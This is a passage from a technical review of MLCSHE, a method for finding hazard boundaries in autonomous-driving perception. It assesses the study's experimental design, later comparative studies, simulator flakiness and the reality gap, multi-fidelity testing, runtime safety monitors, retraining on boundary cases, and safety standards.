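The tuning was also uneven. Sharifi and colleagues adjusted MLCSHE's settings on two standard test problems but gave the genetic algorithm values recommended in a textbook chapter. They explain that there are no recommended values for cooperative coevolution, which justifies tuning MLCSHE but doesn't justify leaving the genetic algorithm untuned. The test problems are mathematical functions that need no driving simulator, so tuning both searches would have taken little computing time.

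They reply that a higher mutation rate would make the genetic algorithm resemble random search and could make it perform much worse, and they say their preliminary runs confirmed this. That objection is fair for a rate of 1.0, but a moderate rate, such as 0.1, might still have narrowed the gap.

The searches also ran on different hardware, MLCSHE on a rented cloud machine and the other two on a desktop computer. The researchers consider the results comparable because every search had the same number of simulations. This accounts for differences in speed, but a slower machine could also change how the car drives if the simulator and the driving software were not perfectly synchronised. Running a few hundred identical cases on both machines would have shown whether this happened.

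Sharifi and colleagues did not compare MLCSHE with any surrogate-model method. They say they found no earlier method that addressed the same problem, and they ruled out DeepJanus because it looks for pairs of inputs with opposite outcomes. Methods such as HiddenGems map scenarios for a fixed vehicle and would struggle with 29 settings, but a tester could fit an ensemble of decision trees, which can handle categories, to the first few hundred cases and use its predictions to choose the next ones. Winkelmann and colleagues had already used such ensembles on driving scenarios in 2021. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether MLCSHE uses 1,300 simulations well or only better than two basic searches do.

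### One car, one rule and one kind of road

The experiment covers only one driving system, one simulator, one safety requirement and urban driving. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and give the time required as the main reason, since testing a second driving system in the same way would have taken another 75 days. They also ran each search ten times instead of the usual 30, and report confidence intervals to compensate.

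They justify testing Pylot in CARLA by noting that CARLA is widely used and that Pylot was the only modular system among the leaders on its leaderboard. They chose urban driving because it is one of the most complex settings, with many interactions between cars and pedestrians, and they expect a motorway boundary to have a simpler shape. That may be true, but a simpler boundary would not necessarily favour MLCSHE. If the boundary had only a few distinct stretches, the genetic algorithm's tendency to concentrate on a small area might be less of a disadvantage.

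Sharifi and colleagues also expect MLCSHE's advantage to grow with the number of settings, because the method splits a large problem into two smaller ones. The experiment can't confirm this, since every run used 29 settings. Varying the number of object tracks from one to four would have tested it directly.

### Later comparisons

Sharifi and colleagues published the study in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a peer-reviewed journal, and made the code, set-up instructions and detailed results public. No one seems to have replicated it independently. The closest evidence comes from two later studies that Lionel Briand also co-authored.

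In the first, the 2024 test of CoCoMEGA, Yousefizadeh and colleagues gave CoCoMEGA and the genetic algorithm the same population size, crossover rate and mutation rate, so one of the main objections to the MLCSHE comparison doesn't apply. At medium settings for severity and distinctness, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 distinct violations per run, compared with 1.8 for the genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. Across all settings, it found 83% more than the genetic algorithm.

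The second study, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tests a program called CoCoMagic. The researchers retrained a driving system and searched for cases in which the old and new versions behaved differently. In one case, the original car stopped for a pedestrian on a crossing in the rain, but the retrained car drove past at close range without slowing enough.

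Each search ran 500 simulations, and the researchers again used the same population size, crossover rate and mutation rate for both evolutionary searches. They ran promising cases three times and took the median result, so a chance event was less likely to count as a finding. At medium settings, CoCoMagic found nearly twice as many distinct cases as either alternative. On average, the two versions of the car differed by 53% more in its cases than in the genetic algorithm's.

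Both studies suggest that splitting the search helps in driving tests, even when the mutation rates are equal. Unlike the MLCSHE experiment, they also show conditions in which a split search does worse. When Yousefizadeh and colleagues required cases to be very different from one another but accepted mild differences in driving, the genetic algorithm found more of them than CoCoMagic. In the CoCoMEGA study, both the genetic algorithm and random search outperformed the split search under similar conditions. This may be because a split search builds many of its cases from the same few halves, which makes them more alike.

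Random search also did about as well as the genetic algorithm at medium settings in both later studies, but it was far behind in the MLCSHE experiment. In the later studies, a case's score depends only on its own drives, not on how many similar cases the search has run. This fits the suspicion that the boundary score put random search at a disadvantage, although the driving systems and goals also differed.

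Neither study replaces a replication, because neither one searched for a boundary or varied the detector's output.

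## How far a simulated boundary holds for a real vehicle

All the drives in the MLCSHE experiment took place in CARLA, so the boundary applies to a simulated car in simulated traffic. It could differ from the boundary on the road for three reasons. The simulator may give different results when it runs the same case twice. Its images may differ from real camera images, which changes what a detector reports. The simulated car and other road users may also move differently from real ones.

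*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that happen in reality, from false alarms, when a simulator produces failures that don't happen in reality. False confidence puts dangerous cases on the safe side of a hazard boundary, and false alarms put safe cases on the dangerous side.

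### When repeated runs disagree

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how repeatable CARLA is with Pylot, the driving system that Sharifi and colleagues used. They ran each of 1,000 random tests ten times, with fixed random seeds and pedestrians standing still on the pavement. Even so, in 64 tests the car came too close to another vehicle (within 0.5 metres) on some runs but not on others.

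The 6% figure understates this problem, because few of the tests were dangerous. In a comparison using equal numbers of tests, the car came too close in 66 tests when each was run ten times and in 19 when each was run once. So nearly every test that could fail failed only some of the time, and a single run missed about 70% of them.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 20 flaky Pylot tests, meaning tests whose results varied between runs. All the differences were physically plausible. For example, the car hit another vehicle on only some runs, or failed to move off when a traffic light turned green. They argue that testers should investigate flaky tests rather than discard them. Some studies discard them, including *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), in which 1% to 5% of tests were flaky. Discarding them would be a mistake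 when mapping a hazard boundary, because a case that is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe may well be close to the boundary.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found much more variation in CARLA with another driving system, TransFuser++. They ran 220 short routes ten times each, and in 96 of them (43.6%) the number of violations changed between runs. The figure is higher partly because every route included a dangerous event, such as a car cutting in, and because they counted a change in any type of violation. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most.

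In 217 of the 220 routes, the runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, or about 0.15 seconds. This suggests that the differences usually begin when CARLA sets up the scenario. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also reported that CARLA runs diverge from identical starting conditions. CARLA runs on a game engine, which does many calculations in parallel, and their order can vary. Osikowicz and colleagues found varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, although they also used a simpler driving program there.

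If a tester runs one case 20 times and the car violates the requirement in 8 of those runs, a single run would have had a 60% chance of recording the case as safe.

How often that misleads depends on what the tester wants to know. If any case with more than a 10% chance of a violation should count as dangerous, "safe" is the wrong label, and a single run gives it 60% of the time. If the tester wants the more common outcome, "unsafe" is the wrong label, and a single run gives it 40% of the time. More runs help much more with the first question than with the second:

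| Runs | Chance that every run is safe | Chance that most runs are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 8% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 27% |

These figures assume the true chance of a violation is 40%. With only 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 22% to 61%, so the danger is clear, but violations could occur in either more or less than half of all runs.

A misleading label does less harm in MLCSHE than this example suggests, because MLCSHE computes its boundary score from the share of unsafe cases in a neighbourhood. If 100 neighbouring cases each have a 40% chance of a violation, running each case once will record about 40 violations, so the measured share will be about right. DeepJanus and GenBo depend on individual labels, so they need repeated runs much more than MLCSHE does.

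Repeating every test takes a long time, though. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which tests would vary and repeated only those. For 1,000 Pylot tests, this took 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, although the worst cases it found were less severe.

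A case that fails in 40% of repeated CARLA runs may fail much more or less often on a road, because real drives vary for different reasons than simulated runs do.

### A small car in simulation and in a real room

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulation with reality using a small remote-controlled car and a digital copy of it. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on an indoor track, using each of two driving systems in turn. One was a neural network, trained on real images, that steered directly from camera input. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path.

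They tested each system in four ways. The first was pure simulation, and the last was the real car with real obstacles. In between were vehicle-in-the-loop testing, where the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, where the car's real sensor data include added virtual objects. These are the runs that ended in failure on the harder track layout in the first room, and on a track in a second room that the camera network had not seen in training:

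| Test | Camera network, first room | Modular system, first room | Camera network, second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle in the loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Real car and obstacles | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation predicted failures that did not occur in reality for the camera network in the first room, and it missed real failures for the same network in the second room and for the modular system.

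The images probably explain most of the camera network's results. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Using the real car with simulated images did not help in the first room.

The samples are small, however. Eight runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 32%. Neither system used an image-based object detector, so the results are only indirect evidence about one. The researchers also say their simple graphics may have widened the gap.

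Such direct comparisons of driving outcomes matter because many studies make only one kind of measurement. Perception was the most common single topic in the 2026 review, with 84 of the 235 studies. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one of four things: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety. More realistic images are not enough evidence that a simulator's safety verdicts are more accurate.

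### When the search sets the detector's output

Image realism is critical when a real detector processes the simulated images. If the detector misses a rendered van that it would find in a photograph, the search puts the boundary in the wrong place, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

MLCSHE avoids this problem because the search sets the boxes itself. The small-car experiment gives this approach some support. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system's planner the correct obstacle positions, both the simulated and the real car completed all eight runs, and the difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

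But this shows agreement only for correct inputs, which caused no failures in either setting. A hazard boundary depends on what happens when the inputs are wrong. A better test would give both cars the same wrong positions, such as an obstacle's position reported half a second late, and check whether they fail at the same delay.

Images can still matter if another component, such as a traffic-light detector, also uses the camera. They can also matter to an engineer who wants to know which side of the boundary a real detector is on, because that requires learning how the detector behaves on real images, perhaps by fitting a perception error model to them.

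Replacing the boxes does not correct the simulated vehicle's motion. The real small car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, but the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. For right turns the difference was only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the researchers had calibrated the simulated car mainly on right turns. The simulated car's braking distance was also about 12% shorter on average, although this difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

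In the earlier braking example, a 12% error would move the boundary at 15 m/s from 27.75 to 30.3 metres. A first detection at 30 metres would then be safe in the simulator but unsafe on the road, even if the detector produced the same boxes in both.

Other road users can move the boundary just as much. Suppose the car is following another vehicle at 15 m/s when that vehicle brakes to a stop. The car again reacts after 0.5 seconds and slows at 6 m/s². To keep the 1.5-metre margin, it has to start at least 9 metres behind if the vehicle ahead also slows at 6 m/s², and 13.7 metres behind if that vehicle slows at 8 m/s². A simulator in which other drivers never brake harder than 6 m/s² would therefore put the boundary almost five metres too close.

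Vehicle-in-the-loop testing would suit MLCSHE well. A real car could drive on an empty test track while a computer simulated the other vehicles and supplied the bounding boxes chosen by the search. Using real brakes and steering would remove the error from simulating the car's motion, and unrealistic images would matter much less than they did for the camera network. Testers could repeat a few cases from each side of the simulated boundary without risking a collision. But the simulated vehicles would still have to move realistically.

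### Simulators built from recorded drives

Developers can also build a simulator from recordings of real drives. A plain recording allows only open-loop tests, so software reconstructs the scene from the recorded images and renders it from wherever the car goes. Generative models learn from real examples and produce new images or traffic.

In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 12 studies that reconstruct recorded drives or sensor logs, six that use neural networks to render reconstructed scenes, and 14 that use diffusion models, a type of generative model. They classify the resulting images as synthetic even if the model learned from real ones. According to the small-car study, generated images can contain errors and take more computing time, and they don't make the vehicle's simulated motion more realistic.

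A developer could check a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives by running the detector on an original recording and on its reconstruction, then comparing the bounding boxes frame by frame. If the detector misses the same vehicles for the same length of time in both, the reconstruction is probably good enough along that path. The check is weaker evidence for drives in which the car brakes late and ends up where the recording car never went, and these drives matter most near a hazard boundary.

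### Screening cases with a cheap simulator

Realistic simulation is slow, so testers may want to screen cases in a faster, less realistic simulator and use the realistic one only where it would change the result. This is called multi-fidelity testing. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses the simulator for each scenario.

To build SimFusion, researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a slow simulator. Fast simulators give the driving system the correct position of every object and use simplified equations of motion, which makes a test 1.8 to 4 times as fast. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree. During an evolutionary search, SimFusion uses the fast simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and the slow one otherwise.

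In tests of two driving systems, Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones.

Those figures overstate how good the low-compute simulators are, since almost all the agreement was about safe drives. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. If that share applies to each driving system, then of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware (1.7 of 23.2) and about 4% for FrenetiX.

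The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the simulators that needed less compute produced about two to three times as many false alarms as missed failures, although the paper says that missed failures were more common.

SimFusion still found the most failures. Each method had the same amount of time per search, and the researchers confirmed the failures in the expensive simulator. The surrogate method in the table skips the simulation when its prediction seems reliable. These are the average numbers of confirmed failures over six searches:

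| Scenario | Cheap only | Expensive only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the compute-intensive simulator, and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also ran that simulator 31% fewer times than the search that used it alone. Collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours for Autoware, but later searches can reuse the classifier.

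Much of this gain apparently comes from mixing two simulators, and the classifier seems to account for less of it than Sorokin and colleagues suggest. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than a random choice of simulator for Autoware, and 22% more for FrenetiX. A random choice would therefore have found about 36 failures per search for FrenetiX, still more than twice as many as the more computationally demanding simulator alone.

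SimFusion looks for failures, and a method that finds them well can still draw the boundary in the wrong place. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator, this time using the more compute-intensive one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did.

Suppose a tester screens a neighbourhood of 100 cases in the low-fidelity simulator and finds 10 unsafe cases, all of which the high-fidelity simulator confirms. The neighbourhood appears to be at the threshold of p = 0.1. But if 20% of the 90 passes are wrong, another 18 cases are unsafe, and the true share is 28%. To correct for this, the tester could run a random sample of the passes in the high-fidelity simulator and add the estimated number of missed failures to the count.

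Another option is to trust a result only when two simulators agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes this because such results should be less flaky. Requiring agreement makes sense for two realistic simulators, but with pairs like SimFusion's it would discard more than 90% of the failures. Agreement also doesn't prove that a result is right, since both simulators may make the same mistake. Even SimFusion's confirmed failures were confirmed only in the simulators CARLA or BeamNG, not on a road.

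## Using the boundary to monitor and improve a vehicle

MLCSHE's developers mainly intend the boundary for use in a runtime monitor, which tracks the system while it drives and triggers a fallback when it predicts danger. Some of them later built such a monitor but trained it on other simulations. Boundary cases can also serve as training data and as evidence in a safety argument.

### From stored cases to an alarm

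The simplest monitor would store every simulated case with its label. On the road, it would combine the current scenario with the detector's boxes from the last few seconds and look up the most similar stored cases. If more than a tenth of them were unsafe, it would trigger a fallback. (In the small taxiing model, the weakest assumption could do this job without any lookup, because it already contains every safe sequence of outputs.)

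A stored case covers a whole drive, but the monitor has data only from the drive so far. If a detector error 25 seconds into a drive caused the violation, the first ten seconds may look normal. Each moment in the training data therefore needs its own label, such as whether a violation follows within three seconds.

The monitor also has no access to the true scene. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* points out that most autonomous systems cannot measure their true state directly. If the detector misses a stopped van, it outputs the same boxes that would be correct for an empty road. Only the scenario distinguishes the two cases. A car can find out the weather and the time of day, but it relies on the detector to count nearby pedestrians.

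An alarm also has to come early enough for the car to brake. At a speed of v m/s, the car needs 0.5 + v/12 seconds between the alarm and the moment it would otherwise violate the requirement, or 1.75 seconds at 15 m/s. Three seconds' warning is enough for automatic braking at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), but a human driver who has to take over and needs three seconds to react would have no time left to brake at any speed.

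Finally, MLCSHE simulated only about 1,300 drives per search, spread over 29 settings, so a lookup would find no close match for most real situations. A trained model can generalise better than a lookup, but it also needs ordinary drives in its training data. If it learned only from cases near the boundary, it might raise alarms in safe situations.

### Forecasting the safety margin

In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained neural networks to forecast how close a vehicle will come to violating a requirement. They generated new simulations for an aircraft and reused an existing data set for a car. They left it to future work to test whether MLCSHE's cases would reduce the training data a monitor needs.

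The forecast has the form

ŷ_{t+1}, …, ŷ_{t+h} = g(h, y_{t−k:t}, o_{t−k:t}, x)

where x is the scenario, o the recent outputs of the network being monitored, and y the recent values of the safety measure. The model looks back k time steps and forecasts h steps ahead. For a vehicle that must stay within 5 metres of a centre line, y is its actual distance from the line minus 5, so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor raises an alarm if any forecast value reaches zero.

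Each forecast is a probability distribution, so the alarm can use either the median or a more cautious value. Suppose the median forecast puts an aircraft 4.2 metres from the line, but the 99.5th percentile is 5.3 metres. If the alarm threshold is between these two distances, only a monitor that uses the 99.5th percentile raises an alarm.

The aircraft used TinyTaxiNet, an open-source network that estimates position and heading from a camera image. The car used Dave-2, a lane-keeping network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. Neither vehicle had an object detector. For the aircraft, the researchers simulated 1,996 taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each, varying the time of day, the clouds, and the starting position and heading. The car's data came from 31 laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow.

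Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), MQCNN and a basic model called Seq2Seq forecast all the time steps at once. DeepAR forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast to make the next. It also doesn't use the outputs of the monitored network. With a horizon of three seconds, the TFT predicted violations best overall. In its results, recall is the share of violations it predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct:

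| Requirement | Recall, median | Precision, median | Recall, 99.5th percentile | Precision, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centre line | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane centre | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The centre-line result is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to predict that an existing violation will continue. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side of the real one. The reported error counts imply about 49,000 forecasts in which a violation occurred, or about 47 for each run with a violation in its test data. The test part of an average run lasts only about 40 seconds, so the aircraft must have been over the limit for nearly all of that time in those runs.

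The heading violations were much shorter, with about five such forecasts per affected run, so they test early warning better. For heading, the cautious setting caught 93% of violations, but about 70% of its alarms were false.

The models were also trained on the earlier parts of the runs and tested on the final fifth of those same runs. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor would work in a new scenario, as it would have to in a car on the road.

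The researchers also tried a 12-second horizon with the aircraft. DeepAR was then the most accurate model, although it was less accurate than the TFT had been at three seconds. It was slow, taking about 10 milliseconds per forecast with 36 seconds of history and much longer with 108 seconds. The other three models took about 2 milliseconds. These times were measured on a data-centre processor, and a vehicle's computer may well be slower.

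For an object detector, the safety measure is the hardest input to supply. An aircraft can use GPS to measure its distance from a centre line. But if the requirement concerns the gap to the vehicle ahead and the camera's detector has missed that vehicle, another sensor has to measure the gap. Sharifi and colleagues suggest a front radar. That would work, but a car with a radar reliable enough for this could brake on the radar's measurement and would have much less need for the forecast.

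### Monitors trained on their own mistakes

Sharifi and colleagues found that their aircraft monitor was least accurate on cloudy afternoons and suggested simulating more runs in such conditions. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) automated this idea for Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

Their monitor reads the messages from Apollo's components: detected objects, predicted paths, the planned path, and the steering and braking commands. It uses the most recent frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The simulator's true positions provide the labels for training, but the monitor doesn't need them while the vehicle is driving. An evolutionary search then looks for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong, and those drives are added to the training data to retrain the monitor. The search also favours less explored parts of the scenario space,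 so that it doesn't keep finding the same mistake.

Cheng and colleagues set the monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of safe frames. In two test scenarios, one on a highway and one in a city, its recall was 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier monitor. Each prediction took 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But at that false alarm rate, the monitor would raise false alarms for a total of three minutes in every hour of safe driving, which is far too often if each alarm triggers an emergency stop.

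*EvoEye* also raises the question of whether boundary cases are the best training data for a monitor. The most useful drives are those the monitor gets wrong, and not all of them will be near the hazard boundary. The boxes in MLCSHE's cases, however, don't come from any particular detector, so a monitor trained on those cases might still work after the manufacturer replaces the detector, though nobody appears to have tested this.

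If the detector misses a van without any warning, every later component behaves as if the road were clear, and Apollo's internal messages may not indicate any danger. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) runs several different perception models and compares their lists of objects to catch such misses. It compares only objects in a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, so a difference over a distant parked car doesn't raise an alarm. If the lists differ over an object inside the zone, the car can switch to a more limited mode, such as a lower maximum speed. This method fails if all the models miss the same object, which is more likely if they were trained on similar images.

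A vehicle also needs a good fallback for when the alarm is raised. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the result of each high-level driving command before the car carries it out. In simulations with deliberately faulty commands, completing the drive depended on both detecting the problem early and recovering from it well. The simplest fallback is to stop, but stopping on a road can be dangerous, and the two fatal Mach-E crashes involved vehicles that had done so.

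### Retraining on boundary cases

Boundary cases can also improve the network. After GenBo found pairs of starting states with opposite outcomes, Biagiola and Tonella placed their track-aware autopilot in the failing state of each pair. They recorded the camera images and the autopilot's steering, added them to the original training data, and retrained the lane-keeping network from scratch.

They did this for the two best versions of the network and tested them on eight new tracks. These are the average shares of drives in which the car stayed in its lane for 30 seconds:

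| Network | Before retraining | With GenBo's pairs | With pairs from a simpler evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third version | 8.75% | 32.8% | 22.8% |
| Fourth version | 18.75% | 32.5% | 19.5% |

Both retrained versions still completed the original track every time. The gains came mostly on tracks the network had already completed occasionally. On one of these, the third version's success rate rose from 21% to 87%. Before retraining, the third version had failed every drive on five of the eight tracks, and after retraining on GenBo's pairs, its success rate was still at or near zero on four of them. The same was true of all four tracks on which the fourth version had failed every drive.

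GenBo's pairs helped more than those from the simpler search, but GenBo also found about five to eight times as many pairs for these two networks, so some of its advantage may come from having more images. Biagiola and Tonella did not retrain a network on an equal number of extra images from ordinary driving, which would have shown how much the boundary itself contributed.

Retraining an object detector with MLCSHE's cases would take an extra step. MLCSHE generates the boxes itself, so the real detector may never make some of the dangerous errors in its cases. A developer could run the real detector on the images recorded with each case, compare its boxes with the simulator's true positions, and keep the images in which it makes a similar error. The training data would then come from situations where the error matters, although the images would be rendered rather than photographed.

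### Checking where an object would matter

Only some detection errors matter, and *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose which parts of a camera image to check more closely.

Their method first runs the detector on a low-resolution copy of the image. It then adds a hypothetical object to the planner's input at one position after another and records where such an object would change the car's action. The detector processes those parts of the image again at higher resolution. It also rechecks the detections that the current action depends on, since one of them could be false. The method repeats these steps until the action stops changing.

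The main planner they tested has three actions. It keeps the car's speed if no object requires braking of at least 1 m/s², decelerates if one does, and brakes hard if an object requires at least 3.5 m/s². Suppose the car is moving at v = 15 m/s and the hypothetical object is stationary, so that stopping within d metres requires braking at v²/(2d). If the car is keeping its speed, an object anywhere in its path within the planner's 80-metre range would change the action. If the car is decelerating, only an object within 32 metres would change it. If the car is already braking hard, no further object can change the action, and the method only has to check whether the braking is justified.

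Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for braking controllers whose action depends only on the most urgent object, the final action is the same as if the detector had processed the whole image at the higher resolution. The proof assumes that the detector gives the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and that the selected parts contain every object that matters. Both assumptions hold only approximately for real images.

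On three collections of recorded drives, the method used about a quarter of the pixels, and its action matched the one from the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. Most frames require no braking, so the harder cases are more informative. When the low-resolution pass had missed the object that most required braking, the actions matched in 88% to 94% of frames. Processing the whole image at a medium resolution used more pixels but matched in only 75% to 81% of these frames.

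But matching a better detector does not make a car safe. The method braked in only 67%, 78% and 49% of the episodes that required braking in the three collections, and running the detector on the whole image did slightly better, at 69%, 82% and 52%. In a closed-loop test of 465 drives in CARLA, the method had preventable collisions in 0.4% of drives (about two), compared with 1.1% (about five) for the whole image, which is too few to show a real difference. The reduction in unnecessary hard braking, from 3.97 to 3.07 times per drive, is better supported.

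A missed object can also change the car's action without causing it to violate a requirement. For example, missing a distant van may delay gentle braking by a second without creating any danger. A hazard boundary could narrow the check to places where a missed object would lead to a violation, but a five-minute simulation is too slow to run while driving. The car would need a fast model trained on the boundary cases, and that model would have the same difficulties as a runtime monitor.

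### Boundary cases in a safety argument

Several standards describe how manufacturers should establish that a vehicle is safe. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe, for example because a sensor performs poorly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data and the argument that the AI is safe. ANSI/UL 4600 requires autonomous products to have a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

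Sharifi argues in his thesis that MLCSHE can provide evidence under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. He treats a misclassified object as a malfunction under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 seems a better fit for such errors, because a network that mislabels a cyclist is usually running as its developers built it.

The boundary's most practical use is probably to set a requirement for the detector. In the braking example, the boundary shows that at 15 m/s the detector has to find a stopped vehicle from at least 27.75 metres away. The manufacturer can test each new version against that distance without repeating the search. Sharifi similarly suggests using the boundary to check that a retrained detector doesn't produce outputs already known to cause violations.

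He also says that comparing a detector's outputs with the boundary can demonstrate that the system meets its safety requirements in the combinations the boundary covers. That claim is too strong for a boundary found by MLCSHE, because at a threshold of 10%, a region on the safe side can still contain up to 10% unsafe cases. A violation found by the search is good evidence of a problem, at least in the simulator, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety. A safety case would also need to establish how often the real detector crosses the boundary, how much of the boundary the search has missed, and how closely the simulator matches real driving.

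Regulators could use the method too. MLCSHE needs only a version of the system that runs in a simulator, so a manufacturer would not have to reveal the design of its networks. Sharifi proposes that either the regulator runs the search or the manufacturer runs it with approved software and reports the results. He also warns against delegating certification to manufacturers, citing the Boeing 737 Max. Letting the manufacturer run the search carries some of that risk, because the choice of simulator, scenarios and safety threshold can determine the result.

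### Driving models trained end to end

MLCSHE works by replacing the detector's boxes, which a driving model trained end to end may not produce. A tester can still vary the scenario and record where the car fails, but this gives a performance boundary, which the tester has to find again after every retraining.

Some of these models, including SparseDrive, which Liao and colleagues tested, still detect objects as an internal step. A tester could try to alter the detected objects at that step. But if later layers also use image features that are not part of the boxes, deleting a van's box may not remove all the information about the van. Retraining can also change those later layers, which would move the boundary.

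Alternatively, the search could control the model's planned path. The boundary would then stay the same when the model changes, because the controller, brakes and tyres stay the same. However, it would mostly describe the physics of the car. A path through a stopped van is unsafe whichever model planned it, and the boundary would not show which perception errors lead to such a path.

Monitoring and retraining are easier to transfer to an end-to-end network than the check with hypothetical objects. Dave-2 is a small network of this kind, and the forecasting study and GenBo both used it successfully, although only to keep a car in its lane without traffic. That check needs a planner that accepts a list of objects. Pham Cong and colleagues made it work without access to a planner's internal calculations, and the chosen path was within half a metre of the one from the whole image in 97.2% of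 scenes. With a model that receives only camera images, they would have to draw each hypothetical object into the image.
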